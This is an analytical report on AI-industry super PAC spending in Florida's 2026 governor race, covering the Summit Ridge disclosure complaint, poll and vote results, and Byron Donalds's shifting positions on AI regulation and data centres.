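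This is what we would expect if the advertisements had worked, but the regional numbers are weak evidence because they come from small samples. The poll's margin of error of 4.7 points for Republican primary voters implies a sample of about 435. If a quarter of them lived in the Tampa Bay market, the result there is based on roughly 110 people and has a margin of about 9 points. The difference between two samples of that size has a margin of about 13 points, which the 14-point gain barely exceeds. The Panhandle has fewer voters, and its 7-point gain could well be noise.

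The figures on the endorsement are mixed too. Awareness was highest in the Tampa Bay area, at 57 per cent, but it was 52 per cent in the Panhandle, slightly below the statewide figure. Voters could also have learned of the endorsement from the news or from Donalds's own campaign. The advertisements may well have helped in Tampa Bay, but the poll cannot separate their effect from everything else that happened between January and April.

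### What happened to the rest of the money

The published figures for the committee measure different things:

| When | Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $5 million | What Leading the Future said it would spend supporting Donalds | NBC News |
| 4 March | $3 million | What American Mission Florida received | Leading the Future |
| March | About $2 million | What the committee put into advertisements | Florida Politics |
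| Mid-2026 | $2.25 million | What Summit Ridge received from Florida campaigns and committees | Transparency USA |
| Mid-August | More than $2 million | Leading the Future's advertising for Donalds, as AdImpact estimated it | Insurance Journal |

The mid-2026 figure comes from Transparency USA's *Payees*, which lists who receives money from campaigns and committees in Florida. Summit Ridge had received $2,251,165.83, making it the tenth-largest recipient in the state. The list does not show who paid Summit Ridge, but the Campaign Legal Center found no Florida client for the company other than American Mission Florida. If the committee paid the full amount, about $749,000 of the $3 million was left, before bank charges.

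AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, still put the spending at "more than $2 million" on the eve of the August primary, so the committee had done most of its advertising in March and added little over the next five months. It had apparently not yet spent all of the first payment, so it did not need the other $2 million that Leading the Future had pledged.

It is unclear whether the remaining $2 million of the pledge arrived. Leading the Future did not answer when a reporter asked about it in July. Its accounts are consistent with a second payment. Koltai reported that it had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million each to American Mission and Think Big. Subtracting those payments and the $3 million for Florida leaves about $9 million of that spending. Running costs up to March and a payment to Build American AI account for about $1.4 million of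 this, so more than $7 million went to other things. Some of it may have gone to Building the Future, the network's super PAC for supporters of data centres.

American Mission Florida's state reports for the autumn would show whether Leading the Future paid it again. But they might not settle whether the group kept its pledge to spend $5 million supporting Donalds, because it could have spent some of that through other parts of the network.

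### The complaint about Summit Ridge

On 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint about American Mission's and Think Big's payments. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported it the next day. The complaint also names American Mission Florida several times, because both American Mission groups used the same company.

Federal committees must report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in a year. By late April, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $4.15 million, about 95 per cent of its spending, and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $6.5 million, 97 per cent of its spending. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or any visible clients outside the network.

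American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertisements, text messages, consulting and website services, and a $2,500 "bank fee". The Campaign Legal Center argues that one new company is unlikely to have done all this itself. It believes that Summit Ridge and Lantern passed the money to other firms, and that the super PACs should have named those firms.

Committees do not always have to name such firms. A campaign that hires an advertising agency can normally report its payment to the agency without listing the agency's own suppliers. The FEC allowed this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, where it relied on several facts:

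- the agency was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it
- the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length
- the agency did not have to work only for the campaign, and expected to have other clients

American Mission Florida is Summit Ridge's second known client, alongside the federal American Mission, and Summit Ridge's defenders could cite this as evidence that it is an independent business. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the second client doesn't show this, because the Florida committee is an "offshoot" of American Mission and Leading the Future finances both. This seems right as far as it goes. A company whose only two known clients get nearly all their money from the same super PAC has not shown that it competes for outside work.

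The rest of the case is less certain because it depends on circumstantial evidence. The Campaign Legal Center concedes that public records do not show whether Summit Ridge or Lantern has its own officers or employees. It infers from the matching dates and addresses that people in the network "almost certainly" helped to create both. Investigators had more evidence in the earlier cases that the complaint cites. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign had paid a firm that a campaign official started, and Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted routing payments through a media company to hide dealings with a firm linked to the white supremacist David Duke.

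The FEC has also been divided over the rule. In 2022, three commissioners who had voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another group, MAGA PAC, said that a committee must name the final recipient only when the company it pays is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center considers that view wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. Its complaint involving Summit Ridge might succeed even under the commissioners' view, because it alleges that Summit Ridge is such a conduit, but it would need proof of where the money went.

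The complaint asks the FEC to investigate and impose penalties. The FEC enforces only federal law, so a decision against American Mission would not change what the Florida committee must disclose to the state. State records currently show who funded American Mission Florida more clearly than who did its work. An FEC decision could still identify the firms behind Summit Ridge, some of which may have made the Donalds advertisements or bought the airtime.

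A filing by American Mission (2026) shows that the network made another payment to Summit Ridge, of $101,980.44, on 5 June, a month after the complaint. The company was still using the mailbox in Reno.

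## What the AI groups spent in the race and how it ended

In mid-July 2026, four months after American Mission Florida's first advertisements, a rival AI group, Public First Action, also began spending to support Donalds. Public First Action wants stronger AI safeguards and usually works against Leading the Future. By 17 August, the day before the primary, each side had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, according to AdImpact estimates published by Insurance Journal. Donalds won the primary by a wide margin and narrowly won the general election.

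### Public First Action's support for Donalds

Public First Action's known backers include Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and other technology executives. The wider Public First network, which includes a Republican super PAC, reports raising $80 million for candidates who favour stricter oversight of AI.

The two networks disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them. Public First wants states to be able to pass their own protections.

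On 17 July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The group began spending for Donalds at about the same time. That spending fits the project's aim, but it is not clear that the project paid for it.

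Public First Action's advertisement praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. American Mission Florida had earlier told Republican voters that Donalds had the president's support.

Chris Stewart, a former Utah congressman who leads Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal that states should have a role to play", especially while the federal government was slow to act. "Unequivocal" is too strong because, according to Insurance Journal, Donalds had also endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires.

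Public First Action and American Mission Florida each took about a month to pass $2 million in spending, American Mission Florida in March and Public First Action just before the primary.

### Allies or access

Both networks claimed Donalds as an ally and could cite something he had said as support. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm supplied most of Leading the Future's money, also personally endorsed him.

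Two outside observers thought the groups were buying access to a likely winner. Bela Sullivan, a researcher at the government ethics group Issue One, told Insurance Journal that the two sides might disagree on policy but agreed that "money gets you in the room". The political scientist Aubrey Jewett said that corporate PACs and interest groups give to gain "access and influence" with the people they expect to win.

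A group that has spent millions helping a candidate can expect the new governor's staff to return its calls, and can then make its case when a bill or an appointment comes up. The access argument therefore doesn't require a secret deal, or even a conversation, before the election. Sullivan thought the groups were trying to secure their position before officials made the most important decisions about AI.

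Some evidence fits this explanation well. Donalds was far ahead in the polls and had much more money than any opponent, so a group that only wanted to help an ally win could have found candidates who needed the help more. Public First Action also passed over Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, who was warning voters across the state about AI and data centres. The simplest explanation is that Collins was unlikely to win, though Public First's focus on AI safeguards rather than data centres may also have been a reason.

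The ally explanation is more plausible for Leading the Future. Collins was campaigning against the data centers that the AI industry needs, so the group had a policy reason to prefer Donalds. It also spent the $3 million on separate advertisements, although giving the money to Donalds's own political committee might have earned more gratitude.

Public First Action may also have wanted to stop Leading the Future from being the only AI group with a claim on the next governor's attention. Insurance Journal reported that the Public First network had been spending millions to counter its rival's influence. The network's Florida campaign began after Leading the Future's. Public First Action may also have hoped that publicly praising Donalds for protecting children would make that position harder for him to abandon.

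Leading the Future did most of its known spending before Public First Action entered the race, so Sullivan's description of the two groups as "trying to out-spend each other" fits Public First Action better.

The Donalds campaign denied that the money could influence the candidate in either direction. "Byron Donalds answers to no one but the people of Florida," said Gates McGavick, its communications director. But Sullivan and Jewett had claimed only that money gets donors a hearing, not that Donalds would take instructions from them.

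### The sums in proportion

Donalds had far more money than either AI group spent. Rohrer (2026), in *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race*, gives the candidates' cash in hand on 1 June, counting their campaign accounts and political committees:

| Group or candidate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| American Mission Florida | $3 million | Received from Leading the Future on 4 March |
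| American Mission Florida | About $2 million | Reported spending on advertisements in March |
| Public First Action | More than $2 million | Advertisements from mid-July to 17 August |
| Byron Donalds | $65.8 million | Cash in hand on 1 June |
| Jay Collins | Nearly $6 million | Cash in hand on 1 June |
| Paul Renner | Nearly $3.2 million | Cash in hand on 1 June |
| David Jolly | $2 million | Cash in hand on 1 June |
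| James Fishback | $112,000 | Cash in hand on 1 June |

American Mission Florida received $3 million, less than 5 per cent of what Donalds had in hand. He raised $14 million in April and May, or about $3 million every 13 days.

By 30 September, Donalds had raised $142.9 million and spent $110.7 million, while Jolly had raised $11.6 million and spent $8.3 million, according to Transparency USA. The AI groups' known advertising, a little over $4 million, equalled about 4 per cent of what Donalds's side had spent. Donalds's fundraising lead over Jolly had grown to more than $150 million by election day, as Payne (2026) reported in *Florida stays red*.

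Each of the two AI groups had spent about as much on advertisements by mid-August as Jolly had in the bank at the start of June. Insurance Journal counted both groups among the top spenders in the race, ahead of Donalds's Republican opponents.

Opponents of the technology industry also spent heavily. Propel Florida LLC, a company formed to fight large technology firms, provided $5 million of Collins's nearly $6 million. That gift equaled Leading the Future's whole pledge for Donalds, and Collins could use it directly, while Donalds had no control over the AI groups' money.

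### How opponents used data centres against Donalds

Collins made opposition to data centres a central part of the primary campaign. The most colourful attacks came from a supporter, Michael Thompson, a Republican from Winter Haven who runs an AI-assisted marketing company. In June, the Miami Herald's *‘The future’ of Florida campaigns has arrived, and it’s created by AI* described several of his AI-generated videos.

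One video is set in 2028, with Donalds as governor of a Florida full of data centres. A man in overalls begs for relief from rising electricity bills, and Donalds orders guards to throw him out while Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, laugh. Collins then arrives as a superhero and kicks Donalds in the face. An account calling itself Collins's official "war room" shared the video on X, where it had more than 70,000 views by 10 June.

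Thompson also made a song, "Data Center Donalds", which Collins called "pretty cool", and another to the tune of "Old MacDonald". Collins's wife, his press secretary and a senior adviser reposted some of this work. Thompson denied coordinating with the campaign.

Altman's appearance linked Donalds to the AI industry, but the videos the Herald described were mainly about electricity bills and data centres, not campaign donations. The newspaper itself noted that a super PAC funded by the industry's giants supported Donalds. A voter who knew that could easily have connected the two, but this doesn't show that Collins made the $3 million itself a major issue.

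Collins could be accused of inconsistency, having voted as a state senator for legislation that included tax incentives for data centres. Collins's and Donalds's stated conditions for data centres were also more alike than the videos suggested. At an event in Polk County, Collins discussed making data centres generate their own power and reuse their cooling water. Donalds wanted them to generate their own power, manage their water use and keep their costs off other customers' bills. Even Thompson objected only to having data centres in Florida, not to data centres in general.

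Renner, who was also running, called the videos "over the top" and said voters deserved debates instead. But Donalds did not debate his opponents before the primary, so they had no chance to question him about the AI money on a debate stage. In June the state Republican Party cancelled its planned debate because only Donalds met its conditions, which included having raised at least $10 million. Donalds declined to join the other three candidates in a podcast debate on 2 July.

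Donalds did respond to the attacks. In July, Jacksonville Today reported that he had "gone out of his way" to discuss concerns about data centres, including in an advertisement that said developers who failed to protect Floridians and their money would not be allowed to build. Donalds was paying to advertise on an issue that American Mission Florida had avoided.

### The primary on 18 August

Donalds won the Republican primary with almost twice as many votes as Collins. The Florida Department of State gives these official results for the four main candidates:

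| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Byron Donalds | 811,131 | 47.79% |
| Jay Collins | 427,014 | 25.16% |
| James Fishback | 177,809 | 10.48% |
| Paul Renner | 145,063 | 8.55% |

Jolly won the Democratic primary with 762,160 votes, or 60.95 per cent, according to the Florida Department of State's *2026 Primary Election* (2026).

Donalds was the favourite before American Mission Florida existed. In January, he led Collins by 30 points in a Mason-Dixon poll and by 39 points in one by the Republican firm Fabrizio, Lee & Associates. He won by just under 23 points. His share of the vote was higher than in either poll, but Collins gained more as undecided voters made up their minds.

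The smaller lead makes it hard to argue that AI money created Donalds's advantage. The advertisements may still have helped him, though, because Collins might have gained even more without them.

In WPTV's *Donalds focuses on affordability as Republican rivals scramble for momentum*, Susan MacManus, a political scientist at the University of South Florida, said that Donalds's name recognition, credibility and endorsement from Trump had made it very hard for his rivals to gain ground. The three-way split in the opposition mattered less than it might seem, since Collins, Fishback and Renner together won only 44 per cent of the vote.

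Donalds called Trump's endorsement important but said that no candidate could rely on it alone, according to *GOP Rep. Donalds will run against Democrat Jolly in Florida's race* (Barrow, 2026). If American Mission Florida's advertisements about the endorsement helped Donalds, they probably did so by telling more voters about an advantage he already had.

### The general election on 3 November

The general election was much closer. The Associated Press called it for Donalds at 9:09 p.m., when he had 50.1 per cent of the vote and Jolly had 48.7 (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). In the full count, Donalds won by roughly 105,000 votes, or 1.3 points, with about 4.14 million votes (50.0 per cent) to Jolly's roughly 4.03 million (48.7 per cent). The Florida Department of State's *General Election Results Reporting Timeline*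 (2025) set 17 November as the date for certifying the results.

Trump had won Florida by 13 points two years earlier, and Republicans had about 1.5 million more registered voters than Democrats. Payne reported that the race had become far more competitive than anyone had expected when Donalds entered it, as voters across the country grew unhappy about high prices and government corruption.

The late polls had Donalds ahead by more than the final margin. A New York Times and Siena University poll of 813 likely voters, taken from 19 to 25 October, put him at 48 per cent and Jolly at 44, with a 3.9-point margin of error. On election morning the polling aggregator VoteHub gave Donalds a lead of 4.4 points and a 68 per cent chance of winning.

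Jolly proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres while the authorities studied their effects on energy and the environment. Donalds wanted to keep building them but said local people should decide and developers should cover the utility costs. Leading the Future therefore had a clearer reason to prefer Donalds to Jolly than it had to prefer him to Collins in the primary, since Collins and Donalds had set similar conditions for building.

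Cameron and Commander wrote that affordability shaped the contest "above all", and they treated data centres as part of it, alongside property insurance, taxes and the Trump administration's agenda. This is a judgement about what the candidates and voters were discussing, not evidence of how many people chose a candidate because of data centres or whether those who did knew about the AI groups' money.

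Trump's support also became less useful after the primary. Jolly called Donalds "Donald Trump's guy". In September, reporters found that Donalds had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website, though the two campaigned together in late October. In a voter survey that CNN published, 55 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance, and 85 per cent of those voters chose Jolly. An advertisement about Trump's endorsement that helped Donalds with Republicans in March could have put off other voters who remembered it in November.

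### Why the results cannot show what the advertisements did

The two groups' advertisements could account for Donalds's primary win only if they moved at least 192,000 voters from Collins to Donalds. The groups had a little over $4 million between them, or about $21 for each of those voters. It is very unlikely that they moved so many for so little, because Donalds was already well ahead and had a much larger campaign fund to persuade the same people.

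The general election is harder to judge because the margin was so small. Jolly would have won if about 53,000 of Donalds's voters, less than 1 per cent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Even a small effect from the AI groups' spending could in principle have been decisive. But so could a small effect from Donalds's own advertising, Trump's rally in October or many other things that happened during the campaign, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

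The timing also makes a large effect in November less likely. The known AI-funded advertisements ran before the primary, so their effect on voters would have had to last through months of other campaigning to influence the general election.

#### The missing comparison group

The effect of the advertisements is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same election would have gone without them. One way to estimate it would be to show the advertisements only in randomly chosen television markets and compare the change in the vote there with the change elsewhere. American Mission Florida instead concentrated on Tampa Bay and the Panhandle.

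Comparing those areas with the rest of Florida would be a poor substitute, because Donalds's campaign and Public First Action were also advertising, and voters elsewhere may have seen just as many advertisements for Donalds. The comparison is even weaker for November, because Jolly had once represented part of the Tampa Bay area in Congress and may have had supporters there as a result.

Another rough check is to compare Donalds with other Republicans on the same ballot. Wilton Simpson, the commissioner of agriculture, won re-election with 51.06 per cent, according to the Florida Department of State's *2026 General Election* (2026). Counting only votes for the two main parties, Donalds had 50.6 per cent and Simpson had 51.1.

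If the AI groups' advertisements had given Donalds a large boost, we might expect him to have done better than Simpson. But Simpson was an incumbent in a less prominent race, and Donalds faced a former Republican who could appeal to some Republican voters. The comparison shows no sign of a boost but doesn't rule one out.

#### Spending in the autumn

It is unclear whether either AI group paid for more advertisements after the primary, when the race was close. AdImpact's published estimates stop on 17 August. Both networks had probably raised enough money to continue. Heavy advertising by either group in October would have been more likely to affect the result than the advertisements that ran in March or July.

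## What Donalds said about AI before and after the spending

By mid-February 2026, before American Mission Florida had received any money, Donalds was publicly saying that Florida should lead on regulating AI. He repeated this on 1 June, after the committee's March advertisements, although Leading the Future wants one national framework. Yet in 2025 he had voted for a bill that would have blocked most state AI rules, and he had privately endorsed a light federal standard, according to Insurance Journal. He has left open what he would do if Congress passed a law overriding Florida's.

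### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. *Patronis Lauds House Passage of 'Big Beautiful Bill'* (Bakich, 2025) lists Donalds among the Florida members who voted for it. One provision would have stopped states from making or enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. The privacy association IAPP reported that the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted laws with criminal penalties. The Senate later voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to The Markup (2025).

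The vote is weak evidence of what Donalds thought about AI, because the ban was part of a budget bill that also included tax cuts and border security, and only two Republicans voted against it. Still, the bill would have failed without his vote, so he evidently did not think the ban was reason enough to stop it.

In December 2025, as Trump prepared his executive order against state AI laws, DeSantis and the candidate James Fishback both defended the states. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida Republicans Protest Data Centers Despite Trump Admin Push* reported that Donalds had instead echoed Trump's theme of winning the AI race, but did not quote him. Wanting the United States to win that race does not necessarily mean supporting federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

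### "Florida needs to lead"

Donalds set out a fuller position in February 2026, the month Leading the Future announced its $5 million pledge. He said on the Fox Business programme *Kudlow* that Florida needed a plan for AI and that its first task was to protect children and keep parents informed about the tools their children use. He agreed that both Congress and the states had work to do on subjects such as deepfakes and intellectual property, but said that "Florida needs to lead on this issue" because he did not want California, New York or Illinois to do so (Bakich, 2026, *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI*).

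Donalds's line about Florida leading is ambiguous. In April, Suncoast Searchlight quoted a version of it, "Florida should lead", as a sign that he wanted more data centres. But on *Kudlow* he said it just after calling for "clear guardrails", so there he was talking about regulation.

He also wanted data centres, provided they generated their own power, stood well back from homes and ranches, and did no damage to the state's waters. "I'm not anti-data center. I'm pro having a plan," he told an audience at Florida Gulf Coast University that month. He suggested that Virginia or California would store Florida's data if the state did not build them. The Miami Herald editorial *Is Florida GOP frontrunner as pro data centers as opponents say?* (2026) found his position more nuanced than his rivals claimed, but added that the industry's support for him also mattered.

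### The break with Trump on 1 June

At a press conference in Miami on 1 June 2026, a Politico reporter asked Donalds whether he and Trump disagreed about anything. Donalds, who had rarely differed from the president in public, named AI policy. He called it a "slight disagreement" and said that "the states do need to lead" in setting the rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026).

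Donalds wanted states to set AI rules mainly because it was too hard to get good policy through Congress, especially the Senate. He wanted those rules to protect minors, give parents more say, and let people control the use of their name, image and likeness. The Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* (2026) reports that he named Texas and Tennessee as other states that could lead. He also sympathised with Trump's aim, which he thought was mainly to stop California.

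These reasons are largely compatible with a federal law. If Congress passed one, Donalds could no longer complain that it was too slow, and the law could keep California from setting the rules. He did not argue that states should be free to regulate AI regardless of what Congress does.

Donalds did not say whether legislators should have passed DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. If he became governor, he said, "We're gonna look at that policy again next year." The package covered all three subjects he had listed, but he did not promise to sign it.

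### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

On the same day, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. It also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. The state wants damages and an end to these practices (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT logs from the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting, which killed two people.

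Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) said the timing made Donalds's split with Trump more striking. But Donalds was answering a reporter's question about Trump, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he and Uthmeier planned the two events together.

The suit shows that Florida can act against an AI company without passing an AI law, since it relies on the state's existing ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Floridians elect their attorney general separately, so as governor Donalds could praise or criticise the case but would not control it.

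The defendants moved the suit to federal court, but in September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court. The judge held that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims, even those based on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge also rejected the argument for "complete preemption", a doctrine under which a few federal laws cover a subject so fully that any claim about it counts as federal. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

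On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was part of the original case, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), and was the latest step reported by the end of September. It went much further than the AI Bill of Rights, which would not have restricted the development of new models.

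### The data-centre advertisement

Donalds's own advertisement on data centres began running in June. In it, he promised a "ratepayer protection plan", under which households would not pay higher electricity bills because of the centres, and said he stood with both Trump and DeSantis. Jacksonville Today quoted his closing warning that developers who failed to protect "our pocketbooks or our people" would not build in Florida.

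Donalds's political committee, Friends of Byron Donalds, paid more than $2.5 million to air the advertisement, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), an NPR analysis. The committee spent more reassuring voters about data centres than American Mission Florida reportedly spent promoting Donalds in March.

Many other candidates were making similar promises. NPR counted more than $45 million spent since January on advertisements mentioning data centres in races for governor and Congress, split almost evenly between the parties. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer was to allow the centres if they paid for their own energy. Donalds had said much the same in February, before the issue became so prominent.

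### The July plan for electricity and water

On 20 July Donalds announced a bill in Congress that was stricter than anything he had proposed for Florida. The *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to new and existing data centres with a power demand of 5 megawatts or more. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, they would have to get all their electricity, including back-up power, from outside the public grid, and all their water from outside the public system.

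Florida's 2026 law is much milder than Donalds's bill, since it applies only from 50 megawatts and lets data centres stay on the grid. The bill's threshold is 5 megawatts, so it would also cover centres far smaller than the "hyperscale" ones WPTV said it was for.

The bill would also give the force of law to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement by technology companies to cover the energy costs of their projects. Signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Donalds Introduces the Protecting Ratepayers Act*, Donalds's office presented the bill as a way to protect households "without stifling our economic growth".

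Brown (2026) reported in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water* that Donalds told the Associated Press the builders were "more than willing" to pay the utility costs. But paying for electricity from the grid is a much smaller demand than leaving the grid, so the companies' willingness to pay is weak evidence that they would accept his bill. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought any willingness to pay more came from fear of a public backlash.

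The bill names no agency to enforce its rules and sets no penalty for breaking them. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, two days before Donalds takes office. The bill is better evidence of what he wanted voters to hear in July than of what he will do as governor. He told the Associated Press that as governor he would concentrate on making data centres more efficient and moving them away from populated areas.

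Two days after announcing the bill, Donalds wrote on X that Florida's new law "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this half true. *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (Putterman, 2026) explains that the law tells the state's utility regulator to "reasonably ensure" that large data centres pay their own costs, but does not cap rates. The law covers four companies, which serve about 75 per cent of the population, but not municipal utilities or rural cooperatives. It also does not protect customers if a data centre's demand raises fuel costs, which utilities pass on.

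In Clearwater on 24 July, Donalds said he favoured slowing the construction of data centres but opposed a statewide moratorium. He said the moratorium New York had just passed was a sign to businesses that the state was "not a place to invest capital", according to WUWF's *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). He made the same argument in September, after winning the primary. WPTV's *Data centers divide Florida governor's race as voters question the AI boom* reported that by then his campaign was also saying communities could refuse data centres.

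### What Donalds said in private

In August, Bloomberg reported in an article republished by Insurance Journal that Donalds had endorsed a light federal AI standard, one of Leading the Future's main goals, in private conversations and questionnaires. But it also reported that he had supported DeSantis's approach in private as well as in public, arguing that states needed to protect children from AI.

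The report did not quote the questionnaires, name the groups that sent them or give their dates. Without the wording, it is unclear whether he endorsed a federal standard that would replace state laws or one that would apply alongside them.

The same report quoted his wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, who had said on Fox Business on 8 August that Washington should "get out of the way" so that AI companies could expand quickly. Nothing in the report suggests that she was speaking for the campaign. Her remark is also ambiguous, because if the federal government simply got out of the way, states would be free to regulate AI, which Leading the Future does not want.

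### Since the election

After winning on 3 November, Donalds repeated his promise about local control. "If a local community says no data center, then no data center," he wrote on X, adding that Florida would protect water, electricity bills and residential neighbourhoods.

On 16 November hundreds of people came to a meeting of the Auburndale City Commission, where residents raised concerns about a proposed data centre's noise, water use, electricity demand and closeness to schools and homes. Fishback, whom Donalds had beaten in the primary, asked him to oppose the project and to use all his powers as governor to stop it. Commander asked the campaign and the transition team for comment but reported no reply by the following day.

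Donalds has not said who speaks for a community. Auburndale's elected officials cleared the site for such uses in 2023, but most of the residents at the meeting seemed to oppose this project. The city is considering a one-year moratorium on future data centres, from which this one would be exempt. The community has approved the project if the city's legal decision is what counts, though present opinion is probably against it. A crowded meeting is a poor sample of a town, but a University of North Florida poll in July found that 68 per cent of the state's likely voters opposed having an AI data centre in their area.

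Craig Agranoff, who teaches politics at Florida Atlantic University, called the project an early test of how Donalds would balance local doubts against the "tech and development backers who supported him". The developer promised $1 billion in new tax revenue over 15 years, which gives city officials a separate reason to let the project go ahead.

Donalds's early appointments reveal little about his AI policy. The best-publicised appointee was the founder of a think tank that had campaigned against child labour protections and trade unions, according to *Byron Donalds' transition team includes founder of billionaire-funded think tank* (Schueler, 2026). Donalds's last reported position on DeSantis's package, from June, is that he would look at it again in 2027.

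### Whether the positions conflict

Donalds can, without contradiction, support a light federal standard and want Florida to protect children until Congress passes one. Other Florida Republicans hold similar views. Senator Tom Leek, who sponsored the AI Bill of Rights, said that states needed a significant voice in where data centres go but that a national standard could help with other aspects of their operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026).

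Donalds could keep both positions if Congress set a federal minimum that let states add stricter rules. His own data-centre bill would work roughly this way, because it sets a national requirement and does not bar states from adding to it. The FRONTIER Act would also allow most of what he has asked for, since it would not override state laws protecting minors.

The 2025 ban would have blocked civil rules on chatbots for children, along with most other state AI regulation, without putting federal rules in their place. Donalds could not support such a law and also insist that Florida lead. His 2025 vote is therefore hard to reconcile with what he said a year later, unless he changed his mind or accepted the ban for the sake of the rest of the budget.

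If the Florida legislature passes a new version of the AI Bill of Rights before Congress acts, Donalds will have to decide whether to sign it, perhaps over the White House's objections. He could keep his promise at little risk by signing a narrow bill on children and parental consent. Approving rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models would set him against both Trump and Leading the Future, and he has never said he wants such rules.

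### What the timing shows about influence

| Period | Who should regulate AI | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Voted for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state rules | Echoed Trump on winning the AI race |
| February 2026, the month of the pledge | Florida "needs to lead", with a role for Congress | Build them with a plan, their own power and distance from homes |
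| March to July 2026 | "The states do need to lead" | Require their own power and water, but no statewide moratorium |
| After July 2026 | No new public position on pre-emption reported | Communities may refuse them |

What Donalds said about regulation changed most between the 2025 vote and February 2026. American Mission Florida did not receive its $3 million until March, so the payment cannot have caused the change, which also went against Leading the Future's main goal. At the June press conference, Donalds still did not advocate pre-emption, which the group may have hoped its advertisements would lead him to do.

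Public First Action's money came too late to explain the change either. By mid-July, when the group began spending, Donalds had already twice taken the position that its advertisement praised. His statements more likely attracted the group's support.

Leading the Future could still have influenced Donalds in ways the dates do not show. It may have pledged its money because he had already given the answers it wanted on a questionnaire. Or its support may have discouraged him from going further, for instance by endorsing the AI Bill of Rights outright. There is no way to know what he would have said without that support, although he already favoured building data centres when the pledge was new.

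Donalds also had links to the AI industry besides American Mission Florida. Putterman reports that he received dozens of campaign contributions from AI companies, and Elon Musk had endorsed him by April. In July WUWF, citing published reports, said supporters of data centres had donated more than $5 million to his campaign. It is unclear whether that total includes Leading the Future's pledge to spend $5 million supporting him, which Bakich and the Miami Herald both wrongly described as money he had received. Because AI money came from several sources at different times, comparing his statements before and after March cannot isolate the effect of any one source.

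Public opinion explains his growing emphasis on data centres better than the donations do, because a candidate with no AI money would also have had good reason to run his advertisement. Between February and July, his conditions for data centres changed less than the effort he put into advertising them. His rivals were attacking him on the issue during those months, and a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 77 per cent of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Half of Republicans said they would oppose one in their community.

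The questionnaires would be more useful evidence than anything Donalds said in public. If he endorsed a federal standard before February, Leading the Future probably chose a candidate who already agreed with it. If he first endorsed one after the pledge, there would be a stronger case, though not proof, that the money influenced him.

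## How far Leading the Future moved into state races

Florida was the first state race that Leading the Future entered, and nobody has reported a larger payment by the group in any state since. The only other known money for a candidate for governor was $800,000 in Kansas. The network also endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures, but most of its known election spending went to congressional races.

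### Why a group that wants a federal rule backed a governor

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single AI law that overrides state laws. Congress has not done so, and states have led on AI regulation for the past three years (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Until Congress acts, a governor can veto a state's AI bill or bargain over its contents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Before signing it, she persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future then supported the final law, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat.

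In Florida, the push for AI regulation came from the governor, so a less interested successor would have helped Leading the Future even if he never vetoed a bill. The group also had reason not to rely on the House, because Daniel Perez, the speaker who blocked the bill, was due to leave the post in November.

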